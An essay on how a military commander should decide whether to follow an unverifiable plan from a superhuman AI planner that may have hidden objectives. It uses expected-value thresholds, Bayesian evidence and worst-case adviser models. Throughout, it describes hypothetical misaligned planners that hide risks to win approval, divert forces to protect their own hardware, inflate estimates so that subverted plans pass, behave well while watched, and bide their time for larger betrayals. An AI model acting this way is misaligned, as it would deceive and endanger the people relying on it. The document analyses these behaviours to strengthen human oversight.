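# Whether to carry out a military plan no one can verify when the AI that made it may have hidden objectives

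## The commander's choice and what makes it hard

An *unverifiable plan* is one whose merits the people approving it cannot establish by inspection in the time they have. Commanders have always approved some plans like this, because war is hurried and the enemy hides what he is doing. The choice is harder when the planner is an AI system that plans better than any human. The commander must then decide whether to carry out a plan that may be better than anything the staff could produce, but may also serve a *hidden objective*, meaning an undisclosed aim that shapes the AI's proposals and differs from the commander's.

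Suppose an army holds a fortified line and expects an attack in two days. The AI system proposes that three divisions leave the line tonight and march by a route that no one on the staff would have chosen. The officers can confirm that the roads exist and that there is enough fuel, but they cannot confirm that the march would win the battle or that the plan was designed to win it. The commander can carry out the whole plan, or she can refuse it and hold the line, as her staff would have advised. She can delay for a day and send out patrols, but by tomorrow the plan may be less effective or useless. Or she can carry out part of it, for example by moving one division and watching what happens, but one division may achieve little and reveal little about what the other two would have faced.

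### The dilemma in "Alien Oracles"

Andrew Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an officer at Army Cyber Command, examine this choice in *Alien Oracles* (2025). They expect advanced AI systems to form strategic judgments far beyond human ability in some domains, because such systems can search enormous numbers of possibilities and learn by playing against themselves. They claim that the more creative a machine's strategy is, the harder it is for a commander to follow. They do not expect explanations to solve this problem in time, because a system can give an account of its plan that an officer finds plausible but that has little to do with the computation behind the plan. So the commander either acts on advice she does not understand, or rejects it and risks defeat by a rival who accepts his own machine's advice.

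Their evidence for the link between originality and obscurity comes mostly from games. In AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, human masters at first took the program's 37th move for a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. Go has fixed rules and an agreed score, so everyone could see who had won. War plans can't be checked this way. In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the Army War College Press, Pfaff (2026) points out that operators cannot know in advance whether an AI-made course of action will work. Even the result may not show whether the plan was a good one, he argues, because a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. Originality also doesn't always bring obscurity, since many original plans are easy to follow once someone has thought of them. But the dilemma still arises if some of the best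 plans are ones nobody can follow before the deadline.

The other half of the dilemma is the threat from a rival who trusts his AI planner. He gains from that trust only if the planner is good and serves him, a condition Hill and Blair leave unstated. If the planner has a hidden objective, his readiness to obey it is a weakness.

Officers discussed much of this in April 2019 at an Army War College conference that Hill helped to organise. According to *How AI Could Change The Art Of War* in Breaking Defense, one expert said that a program can print a proof that its solution is the best one, assuming its information is correct, but the proof is a search tree too large for any human to look through. Another participant asked at what point one gives up on understanding the machine and hits "the I-believe button". The conference also reviewed the traditional principles of war, the rules of thumb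 that military academies teach, and found that AI threatens at least two of them. One is simplicity, which helps plans survive confusion and miscommunication. The other is unity of command, because if an officer has the final say over plans she cannot understand, it is unclear whether she, the machine or its programmers are in command. Andrew Liptak, who took part, recalls in *The [AI]nformation battlespace* that trust in baffling recommendations was a key topic among the working groups, but the meeting produced no final answer.

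### What Sherman knew at Vicksburg

Hill and Blair draw a human precedent from the American Civil War. In the spring of 1863, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant proposed to take the Confederate fortress of Vicksburg from behind by crossing the Mississippi below it and marching into enemy country without a secure supply line. William T. Sherman, one of his corps commanders, thought this reckless. Grant recalled in *Memoirs of General U. S. Grant, Part 3* that Sherman told him privately he was walking into a position that an enemy would gladly manoeuvre for a year to get him into. On April 26, Sherman wrote to his brother that he had less confidence in this move than in any similar undertaking of the war, but that it was his duty to co-operate with zeal (reproduced in Civil War Notebook, 2012). Three days later he told his wife that the plan "will fail must fail" (quoted in *Sherman's "Demon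 Spirit"*, Emerging Civil War, 2021). He did his part anyway. By May 29 he had changed his mind, and he wrote to Senator John Sherman that the move had appeared "too risky" and that Grant deserved all the merit for it. Vicksburg surrendered on July 4.

The parallel with an AI planner is looser than Hill and Blair suggest, because Sherman understood the plan and could list its dangers. The army would have a great river at its back, with strong enemy positions above and below, and all its food and ammunition would have to float past seven miles of batteries or come by a narrow, boggy road. Grant could explain why he accepted these dangers. Sherman wanted to go back to Memphis and advance along the railroad from a proper base. Grant answered that a retreat would so dishearten the North that it would send neither men to hold the bases nor supplies to put in them. Two competent officers weighed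 the same risks differently. A commander can more easily accept a plan like Grant's, which an expert understood and rejected, than one that experts cannot understand.

Sherman did know Grant, however. Hill and Blair write that he "knew and trusted his superior", and his letters support this. In March 1864 he told Grant that, wherever he was, he had known Grant thought of him and would come if he got into a tight place (the text is in Civil War Notebook, 2014). That letter should be discounted slightly, since Sherman was writing to a friend after a string of victories. The letter to his wife is better evidence, because he wrote it while he still expected the campaign to fail. In it he also wrote that he would leave if Grant lost his command and John McClernand, a fellow corps commander, took over, because McClernand had "not a shade of respect for truth". He thought McClernand ignorant of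 war as well, so dishonesty was not his only objection. Still, Sherman was willing to carry out a plan he believed doomed for a commander whose loyalty he did not doubt, but would not serve under one he considered a liar.

A commander deciding whether to follow an AI system's plan has little of this. She has not served beside the system, and it may have behaved as it did because she was watching. Grant was going with his army and would share in its defeat, whereas a planning system may lose nothing when the troops are defeated. Sherman was also obeying an order from Grant, who was responsible for the campaign, but the commander outranks her software, so the decision to follow it is hers.

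### Error and hidden objectives

Sherman only had to ask whether Grant was mistaken, but a commander with an AI planner must also ask whether it is *misaligned*. A planner or adviser is misaligned if it pursues objectives other than those of the person it serves. It need not be malicious. Suppose a system was rewarded in training for plans that officers approved. It may have come to aim at approval, and so leave out a risk that would have led them to reject the plan. Or suppose it aims to keep its own hardware running, and assigns a brigade to guard a power station that the army does not need. Both plans are *subverted*, meaning that the planner has used them against the commander's purposes.

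The staff cannot identify a subverted plan just by looking for moves that experts would not make, because a brilliant plan also contains such moves, for reasons the experts cannot see. The usefulness of an observation depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the observation is if the plan is subverted than if it is honest. Suppose that forty in a hundred honest plans from a superhuman planner contain a baffling march, and forty in a hundred subverted ones do too. The ratio is then 1, and the commander cannot use the march to judge which kind of plan she has. A capable misaligned planner would also try to keep the ratio near 1 for everything else the staff is likely to examine, but it can do this only to the extent that it can predict what they will examine.

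A planner working from a faulty map misplaces bridges without regard to anyone's interests, and some of its mistakes will even help the commander, whereas a planner with a hidden objective can choose which bridge to misplace. An error-prone planner also tends to make errors in exercises, so its record is some evidence about its next plan, at least where the exercises resemble the war. A misaligned planner may plan faultlessly in a hundred exercises because nothing in them is worth betraying the commander for. Greater ability makes honest mistakes rarer but a concealed aim harder to find. Hill and Blair would compare the outputs of several independently built systems before acting, but they write about machines that are opaque and sometimes wrong, not machines with aims of their own.

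Even the outcome may not show whether the AI subverted the plan. Pfaff's point about failed and successful plans applies more strongly here, because an honest plan can fail through bad luck and a subverted one can still win the battle. After a victory, the commander may never notice that the brigade at the power station was missing from the fight.

### The quantities in the decision

A commander who cannot tell what kind of plan she has can still ask how likely each kind is and how much is at stake. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as heads on a fair coin has a credence of 0.5 in rain. The *default* is what happens if she refuses the plan, which in the example is holding the fortified line. She measures gains and losses against the default. Much of the quarrel at Vicksburg was about the default, since Sherman thought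 going back to Memphis was safe and Grant thought it would lose the war.

Five symbols cover the rest. The numbers are invented for the three-division march, and they count lives for simplicity.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m | The credence that the planner is misaligned | She thinks one such system in ten is misaligned and knows nothing special about hers: m = 0.1 |
| s | The chance that a misaligned planner uses this plan against her | The march offers a fair opening for mischief: s = 0.3 |
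| p | The credence that the plan is subverted, m × s | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |
| G | The expected gain over the default if the plan is honest | The march saves 1,000 lives on average, compared with holding the line |
| L | The expected loss below the default if the plan is subverted | The march costs 20,000 more lives than holding the line |

G is an average over every possible outcome of an honest plan, including failure through error or bad luck, so ordinary mistakes lower G. p and L account for hidden objectives.

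The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For executing the plan in the example, it is 0.97 × 1,000 − 0.03 × 20,000, or 370 lives better than the default. If the commander decides that a misaligned planner would certainly use an opening this good, s becomes 1 and p becomes 0.1. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 20,000, or 1,100 lives worse than the default. The result changes from positive to negative even though she has learned nothing new about whether the system is misaligned. This is a reason to keep m and s separate, because m is a belief about the planner, while s changes from one plan to the next. A disloyal planner could gain a great deal from a plan that puts the air defences under its control, but almost nothing from a plan to repaint trucks.

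Expected value alone also leaves out whether a choice can be undone. A choice is *irreversible* to the extent that no later decision can restore the options it closes. Once the three divisions have left and the enemy has occupied their trenches, the commander cannot go back to holding the line. Refusing the plan sometimes keeps her options open, but if the enemy attacks in two days and the line breaks, she can no longer order the march.

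### What AI planning aids do in late 2026

The planning aids that the US military has described publicly are far from a planner of this sort. The largest new programme, Agent Network, began in June 2026. Its announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes tools for turning intelligence into options for commanders faster. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) According to MeriTalk, humans supervise the software agents that support the planning. In July the Army Research Laboratory took COA-GPT, a system that drafts and compares courses of action, to a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California. The Army's account, DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, calls the system an experimental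 platform and a testbed. US Space Command tried three AI tools on its 2026 campaign order at a four-day meeting in November 2025, and staff verified the output, as Clarence Oxford (2026) reports in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*.

*The Machine Staff*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software took less than a minute to build courses of action that evaluators rated 97 percent viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. "Viable" here means roughly that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and available forces, which is a much lower bar than beating an enemy who adapts. The vendor had also cleaned and translated the data beforehand. Experienced operators still had to check the options, and they found hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of them unworkable.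 One operator called the output an "80 percent solution".

The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" in November 2026, but the new name is not strong evidence of a new mission. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) quotes the Pentagon as saying that the mission stays the same. Military scholars describe present systems as aids that need supervision. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Vincenzo Gallitelli, 2025) uses COA-GPT as its main case and warns against relying too heavily on outputs when nobody can see how they were produced. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Oliver Hochfellner, 2026) grants that AI can emulate some elements of operational planning and, for that reason, cautions against relying on it uncritically.

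Still, a plan can be unverifiable without being superhuman, because the definition depends on the time available as well as the difficulty. An officer who could have found the faults in the Nellis plans in an afternoon might have missed them in one minute, and armies want such tools mainly for their speed. *The Machine Staff* identifies a risk that officers will trust polished output they did not build and cannot easily check. It predicts that better models may make this worse, because more coherent prose can hide a weak assumption.

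## The expected-value threshold for acting

In the example of the three-division march, the commander should execute the plan if her credence p that it is subverted is 3 percent, and refuse it if p is 10 percent. The two choices are equally good at some value between these figures, called the *threshold credence*, p*. Above p*, refusing is better.

### Deriving the rule

The commander measures gains and losses from the default, so refusing is worth 0. If she executes, she gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. Executing is therefore better than refusing when

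(1 − p)G > pL

The left side is G − pG. Adding pG to both sides gives G > p(G + L), and dividing by G + L gives

p < G/(G + L)

So p* is G/(G + L). For the march it is 1,000/21,000, or about 4.8 percent. The rule is easier to remember as odds. If she stands to lose ten times what she stands to gain, she should act only if she thinks the plan is more than ten times as likely to be honest as subverted.

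Suppose an honest plan succeeds 80 percent of the time and leaves the army 60 points better off, and fails 20 percent of the time and leaves it 40 points worse off. A point can stand for lives, ground or anything else the commander wants to secure. G is then 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40, or 40. If a subverted plan leaves the army 400 points worse off and refusing leaves its position unchanged, p* is 40/440, or about 9 percent.

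Doctors have known this rule since the 1970s. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor who can run no more tests should treat it. They put the threshold at 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Acting on an honest plan is like treating the sick patient, and acting on a subverted plan is like treating the healthy one. With G in place of B and L in place of H, the formula gives 1 − p*, the lowest probability of honesty at which the commander should act. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic*, add the risk that the treatment fails even when the diagnosis is right, much as G here includes the honest plan's 20 percent chance of failure.

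Legal theorists derive a standard of proof in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9. The entry adds that how often courts go wrong also depends on the cases that reach them, so the threshold alone does not determine it. Likewise, if a commander has a 9 percent threshold but most of the plans she executes have a 1 percent chance of being subverted, she should expect well under 9 percent of them to be subverted.

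In the medical literature, Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the classic formula assumes that probabilities and values are independent, and that doctors break this assumption when they define a disease by the outcome the treatment is meant to prevent. A commander would make a similar mistake if she called every plan that ended badly "subverted". She would then count ordinary failures twice, because they would raise p after she had already subtracted them from G.

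The formula also assumes that she must choose now between executing the plan and refusing it. Pauker and Kassirer showed in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) that a doctor who can still order a test needs two thresholds, one for testing and one for treating.

### How the default changes the threshold

Suppose that refusing the plan means a defeat worth −60. The honest plan is still worth 40 and the subverted plan −400, but the commander now measures both from −60. G becomes 100, L becomes 340, and p* rises to 100/440, or about 23 percent. She should now accept more than twice the risk of subversion, even though the plan is no better and the planner is no more trustworthy.

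| Value of refusing | G | L | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 20 | 420 | 4.5% |
| 0 | 40 | 400 | 9.1% |
| −60 | 100 | 340 | 22.7% |
| −200 | 240 | 200 | 54.5% |

G + L is 440 in every row because it is the difference in value between the honest plan and the subverted one, which doesn't depend on the value of refusing. Each one-point drop in the value of refusing therefore raises the threshold by a little under a quarter of a percentage point. A commander facing near-certain destruction should be willing to follow an adviser she thinks is probably disloyal. Hill and Blair's warning about a rival who trusts his own machine also raises the threshold, because it makes refusing look worse.

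### Why a misaligned planner may offer a sound plan

The commander should execute the plan when p, the probability that the planner is misaligned and is using this plan against her, is below the threshold p*. Most of what she knows about the planner bears on m, her credence that it is misaligned. Since p = m × s, where s is the chance that a misaligned planner uses this particular plan against her, she should execute when m is below p*/s. If p* is 9 percent, m must be below 9 percent when s is 1 and below 30 percent when s is 0.3. If s is 0.05, she should execute even if she is certain that the planner is misaligned, because p can't exceed 5 percent.

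Following a planner known to be disloyal may be reasonable, because such a planner can have good reasons to plan honestly. A system that wants to keep its hardware running doesn't want the enemy to overrun the building that houses it, so its aims in this battle may match the commander's. The plan may also offer it nothing it wants. Or it may be waiting to subvert a major plan, a chance it would lose if the staff caught it subverting a minor one. In that case s is low for small plans because the system is holding out for large ones, where s is high.

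Some subverted plans are still better than the default. If the planner diverts a brigade to guard a power station but the army still wins a battle it would have lost under the default, L is negative, and executing the plan is the right choice whatever p is.

To estimate s, the commander has to judge what a misaligned planner would want and what it would risk to get it, and she may have little idea of either. She does not need s if m is below p*, because p cannot exceed m. Otherwise she has to estimate s or treat it as 1, which is a first step towards rules that assume the worst of the planner.

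### What a strange plan reveals

The commander's staff will probably want to revise p when they see how strange the plan is. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how CIA analysts tried this rule on warnings of war. If a country is twice as likely to move troops to a border when it is about to attack as when it is not, a report of such a movement doubles the odds of an attack.

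Suppose the commander starts with p at 5 percent, so out of 1,000 such plans she expects 50 to be subverted and 950 to be honest. If 40 percent of each kind contain a baffling march, as before, then 20 subverted plans and 380 honest ones contain it. After she sees the march, her credence that the plan is subverted is 20/400, which is still 5 percent, so the march should not change her decision. If the threshold is 9 percent, she should execute the plan. If she had started with p at 15 percent, she should refuse, but she should also refuse an ordinary-looking plan with the same p, G and L.

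Zlotnick describes experienced analysts facing the same difficulty in a crisis. A large power has threatened a small neighbour for weeks with grim warnings and military alerts. By the time it moves troops to the border, the only peaceful explanation left is that it is applying extreme pressure without meaning to invade, and a power doing that would move troops too. The likelihood ratio of the movement is therefore close to 1 at the time, even though the movement looks like strong evidence in hindsight. A superhuman planner's strange moves are similarly weak evidence of hidden objectives, because they have an equally good innocent explanation.

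However, a ratio just above 1.9 is enough to change the decision, because it raises the odds of subversion from 1 to 19 (5 percent) to above 1 to 10 (the 9 percent threshold). If refusing means the defeat valued at −60, the ratio has to be above about 5.6.

A particular strange move can also provide information that strangeness in general does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a murder suspect who was seen driving into a small town before the killing. The prosecution claims he came to commit the murder, while the defence claims he was visiting his mother. The sighting fits both accounts equally well, but it is still relevant because it helps to show that he was in town. Similarly, the staff can ask who benefits from a baffling march. If it leaves a strong guard around the planner's own data centre, a planner that protects its hardware would be more likely to propose it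 than an honest one would. This works only if the planner did not foresee the question.

Several weak clues can add up if they are independent. Two such observations, each with a ratio of 1.4, have a combined ratio of 1.96, which is just enough to raise the commander's estimate from 5 percent to above the 9 percent threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of evidence that isn't independent, in which two security cameras are pointed at the same spot. If one records a man who merely looks like the suspect, the other probably will too. Likewise, if two officers distrust a plan because of the same odd march, the commander should not count their suspicion twice.

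### When the planner supplies the numbers

The planner can also affect the decision without changing p. Staffs would use such a planner partly because it estimates outcomes better than they can, so the commander's figures for G and for the default may well come from it. If the planner is misaligned, it can set those figures to raise the threshold until its plan passes.

Suppose that holding the line is really worth 0 and that p is 15 percent. Executing is then worth 0.85 × 40 − 0.15 × 400 = −26, compared with 0 for refusing. But the planner reports that the line will break and that refusing will lose 60 points. The threshold rises from 9 to 23 percent, and the commander calculates that executing is 34 points better than refusing. She makes the wrong choice even though she followed the rule correctly. Exaggerating the plan's chance of success would have helped the planner less. If it had claimed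 95 percent instead of 80, the threshold would have risen only to about 12 percent. The planner could also understate L, for example by describing the worst outcome as the loss of one division when all three are at risk.

She can't ignore the planner's figures, because an honest planner would also warn her of a coming defeat, but she can treat the warning as evidence about the planner. Suppose that before hearing from the machine, her staff thought there was a 10 percent chance that holding the line would go so badly. An honest and accurate planner gives this warning only when it is true, so she would expect it 10 percent of the time. A planner trying to get a subverted plan accepted might give it every time. The likelihood ratio is then 10, which raises a prior credence of 5 percent to about 34 percent. That is above even the 23 percent threshold, so she should refuse.

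If the staff had already put the chance of defeat at 50 percent, the ratio would be only 2, p would rise but stay below 10 percent, and she should execute. An independent estimate of the default is therefore very useful to her, and it is easier to get than an independent estimate of G. The default is what her own officers would do, and they know far more about holding a line than about a march none of them understands.

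### Trusting one plan and trusting every plan

The commander would need much more trust in the system to issue a standing order to carry out whatever it proposes than to approve a single plan. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasons formally. It models a person, the principal, who can leave a decision to an agent whose beliefs and values she is unsure of. In the model, the case for doing so depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its *reach*, meaning the range of decisions and options open to it.

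Suppose first that the principal wants to delegate every decision she might face. If the agent shares her values, she must *totally trust* its beliefs, meaning that whenever she learns it expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she must come to expect at least that amount too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if its values may differ from hers, then whenever she would prefer one act to another after learning what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer that act too. This must hold for every pair of acts because she might delegate a choice between any two. If she and the agent ranked a pair differently, she would do better to make that choice herself.

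Delegating one kind of decision takes much less. In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it shut. If she decides alone, she opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob knows one value that the box does not contain. If he had Alice's values, letting him decide would earn her about 2.33. But his payoff from opening the box is equally likely to be 4 higher than hers or 3 lower, so he sometimes opens a box that she would leave shut if she knew what he knows, or the reverse. With these values he earns her about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

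In another example the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. Alice would leave it shut, because opening it loses $12.50 on average. Bob again has inside information, but he weighs payoffs by their square roots, so to him a loss of 400 is only four times as serious as a loss of 25. He therefore takes some risks that she would avoid. Letting him decide is still worth about $23 to her, compared with $29 if he shared her values. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate even if Bob charges $50. This is wrong if Alice cares about expected money, as the example assumes, because the fee is more than the $23 she gains and she would do better to leave the box shut. Their score credits Bob for losses he avoids, and the way they include the fee makes those losses larger.

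Reach matters most for a superhuman planner, which can propose plans that the staff would never have found. Herrmann and colleagues note that even an agent that tries to minimise Alice's payoff can be worth using if the worst option it can choose is better for her than the best she could choose herself. Reach can also open up much worse options, so it can increase both G and L for the commander.

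Their results support judging each plan separately, as the threshold rule does, since s, G and L vary from plan to plan. The agent in their model chooses according to its beliefs and values and doesn't adapt to the principal's rule for delegating. The model therefore leaves out the danger that a planner could design its subverted plans to pass if it knew the commander's threshold.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

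The first of three objections to the rule is that p* falls towards zero as L grows. If G is 40 and L is 40 million, the commander should refuse whenever p is above about one in a million. Anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could then block any plan. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price accepts part of what makes the rule look extreme, arguing that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. He replies to Pascal's mugging that the experts who raise a concern have to help judge whether its probability is more than negligible, and that the probabilities they claim for advanced AI are far from tiny. But his principle is mainly about which risks deserve attention. Considering a risk takes little effort, whereas refusing a plan may lose a battle, so a commander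 can take a remote danger seriously and still act.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) offers a different reply. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, or that not dropping it will. Without a plausible mechanism linking one of the choices to the disaster, the two remote possibilities cancel out. The commander can apply the same test. A plan that puts the air defences under the planner's control has an obvious way of causing a catastrophe, which refusing the plan would prevent. A plan to repaint trucks has none, so imagining a larger catastrophe should not count against it. Where a mechanism exists, the low threshold seems right, since few people would hand over the air defences for a gain of 40 points if doing so carried even a small chance of losing the country.

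### A mistaken estimate of p

The commander's figure for p may be wrong. Price recalls that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the rule had been to launch only when the risk was below 1 in 1,000, NASA would have launched on the managers' figure but not on the engineers'.

Ord and colleagues show how to allow for such errors. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, but the argument may have a flaw. The overall probability is

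P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Experts do miss serious errors. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Their model had left out a contribution from lithium-7.

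Suppose the planner's developer argues that p is 1 in 100,000. The commander thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and that p is 10 percent if it is. Her own estimate of p should then be about 0.5 percent, 500 times the developer's figure. This is still below the 9 percent threshold, so she should execute the plan. If L were 20,000 instead of 400, the threshold would be 0.2 percent, and allowing for a flawed argument would change her decision from executing the plan to rejecting it.

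Ord and colleagues add that the correction matters little when the estimate is already around 10 percent. That holds if flaws are rare, but arguments about the aims of an AI system may well fail more often than one time in a thousand. If the commander's estimate is 10 percent and there is a 20 percent chance that the reasoning behind it is flawed, her overall credence could be 8 percent or 18 percent, depending on whether she thinks p would be 0 or 50 percent if the reasoning is flawed. These figures fall on opposite sides of the 9 percent threshold. Doubt about an estimate in this range is therefore not in itself a reason to refuse, because the error could go either way. If she must choose now, only her average credence matters. If she thinks 2 percent and 14 percent are equally likely to be the right figure, she should act as she would at 8 percent.

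Ord and colleagues set deliberate fraud aside, but the commander has to consider it. If the planner helped write the argument for its own safety, that argument is most likely to be flawed when the plan is subverted. A second argument reduces the risk only to the extent that it is independent of the first, so another assurance from the same planner adds little.

### Risk aversion when survival is at stake

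Expected value treats a loss of 400 points as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 40. If 400 points is the whole army, this may be wrong, because a commander who loses her army can't make up the loss in later battles.

Part of the answer is to value the loss, L, properly. If losing the army also means losing the war, L should include the loss of the war. The commander may also mind losses more than she values equal gains. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this preference in patients by multiplying the harm by a weight. If she counts every point of loss twice, L becomes 800 and the threshold falls from 9 percent to under 5 percent.

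Some people think no such adjustment fully captures risk aversion. Ord and colleagues observe that, on either view, a risk of harm is at least as bad as the expected loss. So if refusing is safe, a risk-averse commander should refuse any plan that fails the expected-value test, though a plan that passes may still be too risky for her.

But refusing is often risky too, and then risk aversion can favour the plan. Suppose that if the commander refuses, there is a 20 percent chance that the enemy breaks the line and destroys the army. An honest plan carries a 2 percent chance of destruction, and a subverted plan makes it certain. A commander who cares only about the army's survival should execute the plan if p is below about 18 percent, twice the threshold in the original example.

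Survival over a whole campaign depends on m as well as on p. Suppose the commander executes twenty plans, each with a p of 5 percent. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one plan was subverted would be about 64 percent. But all twenty come from the same planner, which is either misaligned or not, so the chance cannot exceed m. If m is 10 percent and s is 50 percent for each plan, it is just under 10 percent. If the planner is misaligned, however, she is almost certain to execute a subverted plan before the campaign is over.

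## Rules that assume the worst of a disloyal adviser

A commander who cannot estimate s, the chance that a misaligned planner uses this plan against her, can set it to 1. She can go further and assume that a misaligned planner will always do whatever hurts her most, so that she needs no theory of what it wants. This rule protects her even if the planner learns it and designs its plans to pass, but she will sometimes turn down good advice.

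### Weighing the best case against the worst

The most cautious rule of this kind, maximin, ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. If the three-division march could destroy the army and holding the line could not, a commander who follows maximin refuses the march even if she is 99.9 percent sure that the planner is loyal.

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a milder rule for people who have too little evidence to assign probabilities. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, the decision maker chooses a weight for each option's best outcome, puts the rest of the weight on its worst, and picks the option with the highest weighted average. Suppose a plan could gain 60 points at best and lose 400 at worst. With equal weights it scores −170, and with 90 percent of the weight on the best case it scores +14.

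Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow later showed that a few seemingly harmless conditions force a decision maker to consider only these two extremes. For example, it should not matter which state of the world brings which outcome, and dividing one possibility into two finer ones should not change her preferences. Suppose the enemy may deploy in three ways. Plan A gains 60 points against two of them and loses 400 against the third. Plan B gains 60 against only one of those two and loses 400 against the others. Plan A is never worse than plan B and is sometimes much better, but both have the same extremes, so the rule ranks them equally. Adding a requirement that she prefer plans like A makes the conditions contradictory.

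In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) borrow Hurwicz's idea but avoid most of this trouble. They use ordinary probabilities for the state of the world and assume the worst only about what a misaligned adviser will report.

### When the commander can only act or hold

In their model, an adviser knows something about the situation that the commander does not. With probability α, the *alignment probability*, it reports truthfully. Otherwise it sends whatever message would hurt her most, given how she responds to messages. α is her credence that the adviser is aligned, so it equals 1 − m. She chooses the way of responding that gives the highest value of

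α × (average result with a truthful adviser) + (1 − α) × (average result with the most damaging adviser)

Dworczak and Smolin assume the worst because their commander cannot reliably predict how a misaligned AI system would misbehave, so she wants a guarantee that holds whatever it sends. They do not claim that such a system would really be this hostile.

Suppose she can only attack or hold, and has no information of her own. G and L mean something slightly different here because they are averages over all the situations the adviser might report. G is the average gain from attacking, counting zero for situations where an attack would fail. L is the average loss, counting zero for situations where an attack would succeed.

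If she ignores the adviser, holding is worth 0 and attacking is worth G − L. If she follows it, a truthful adviser recommends attacks only when they pay, which earns her G. The most damaging adviser recommends them only when they fail, which costs her L. Following the advice is therefore worth αG − (1 − α)L. This is better than always holding when α > L/(G + L), and better than always attacking when α > G/(G + L). Both must be true, so she should follow the adviser only when

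α > max(L, G)/(L + G)

Dworczak and Smolin prove that no compromise does better. Above this bar she should trust every message, and below it she should trust none.

If an attack gains 40 points in half the situations and loses 400 in the other half, G is 20 and L is 200. The bar is 200/220, or about 91 percent. This agrees with the simple threshold for stakes of 40 and 400, which was a 9 percent credence in subversion.

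The bar also depends on how often attacking is worthwhile. If it is worthwhile in nine situations out of ten, G is 36, L is 40 and the bar is only about 53 percent, because a misaligned adviser has few chances to recommend a disastrous attack. In 1,000 cases with α at the bar, a truthful adviser recommends an attack about 474 times and a misaligned one about 47 times. About 9 percent of the recommended attacks would therefore be disastrous, which again matches the simple threshold.

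A commander with an AI planner probably should not count on this lower bar. The adviser in the model can lie about the situation but cannot add to her options. A superhuman planner writes the plans, so it may find a ruinous one even when an ordinary attack would succeed. If a misaligned planner can always do this, the bar returns to about 91 percent.

### Why the bar never falls below one half

The larger of G and L is always at least half of their sum, so the bar cannot be lower than 50 percent. It is exactly 50 percent when G and L are equal, and at that point a misaligned adviser's bad recommendations cancel a truthful adviser's good ones. Doing the opposite of what the adviser recommends does not help the commander, because a misaligned adviser that expected this would tell the truth.

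When G is larger than L, the confidence she needs rises again, this time because she would attack without any advice and a misaligned adviser could talk her out of attacks that would have succeeded. If G is 200 and L is 20, she needs the same 91 percent confidence before she follows advice not to attack.

When refusing was worth −200, the simple rule required α to exceed only about 45 percent. With the same stakes, a gain of 240 and a loss of 200, and each situation equally likely, Dworczak and Smolin's threshold is about 55 percent. The two thresholds are compatible because between them the commander should attack whether or not the adviser recommends it, so she isn't relying on its advice. But if only the planner can supply the plan, she can't attack without it, and the simple rule is the better guide.

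### Moderate advice and extreme advice

Trust can vary by degree when the commander has her own evidence or a wide range of possible responses. Dworczak and Smolin illustrate this with a doctor who has interviewed a patient and must decide whether to order more tests. An AI system examines an X-ray and reports the probability that the patient is sick. In the simplest version, a correct decision is worth the same to the doctor whether the patient is sick or healthy, and every value of her estimate and of the system's is equally likely.

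Her best rule has a *trust region*, a range of reports that she takes at face value. She treats any report outside it as if it were at the nearest edge. Their formula gives these ranges:

| Alignment probability α | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None: she ignores the system |
| 75% | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.08 to 0.92 |

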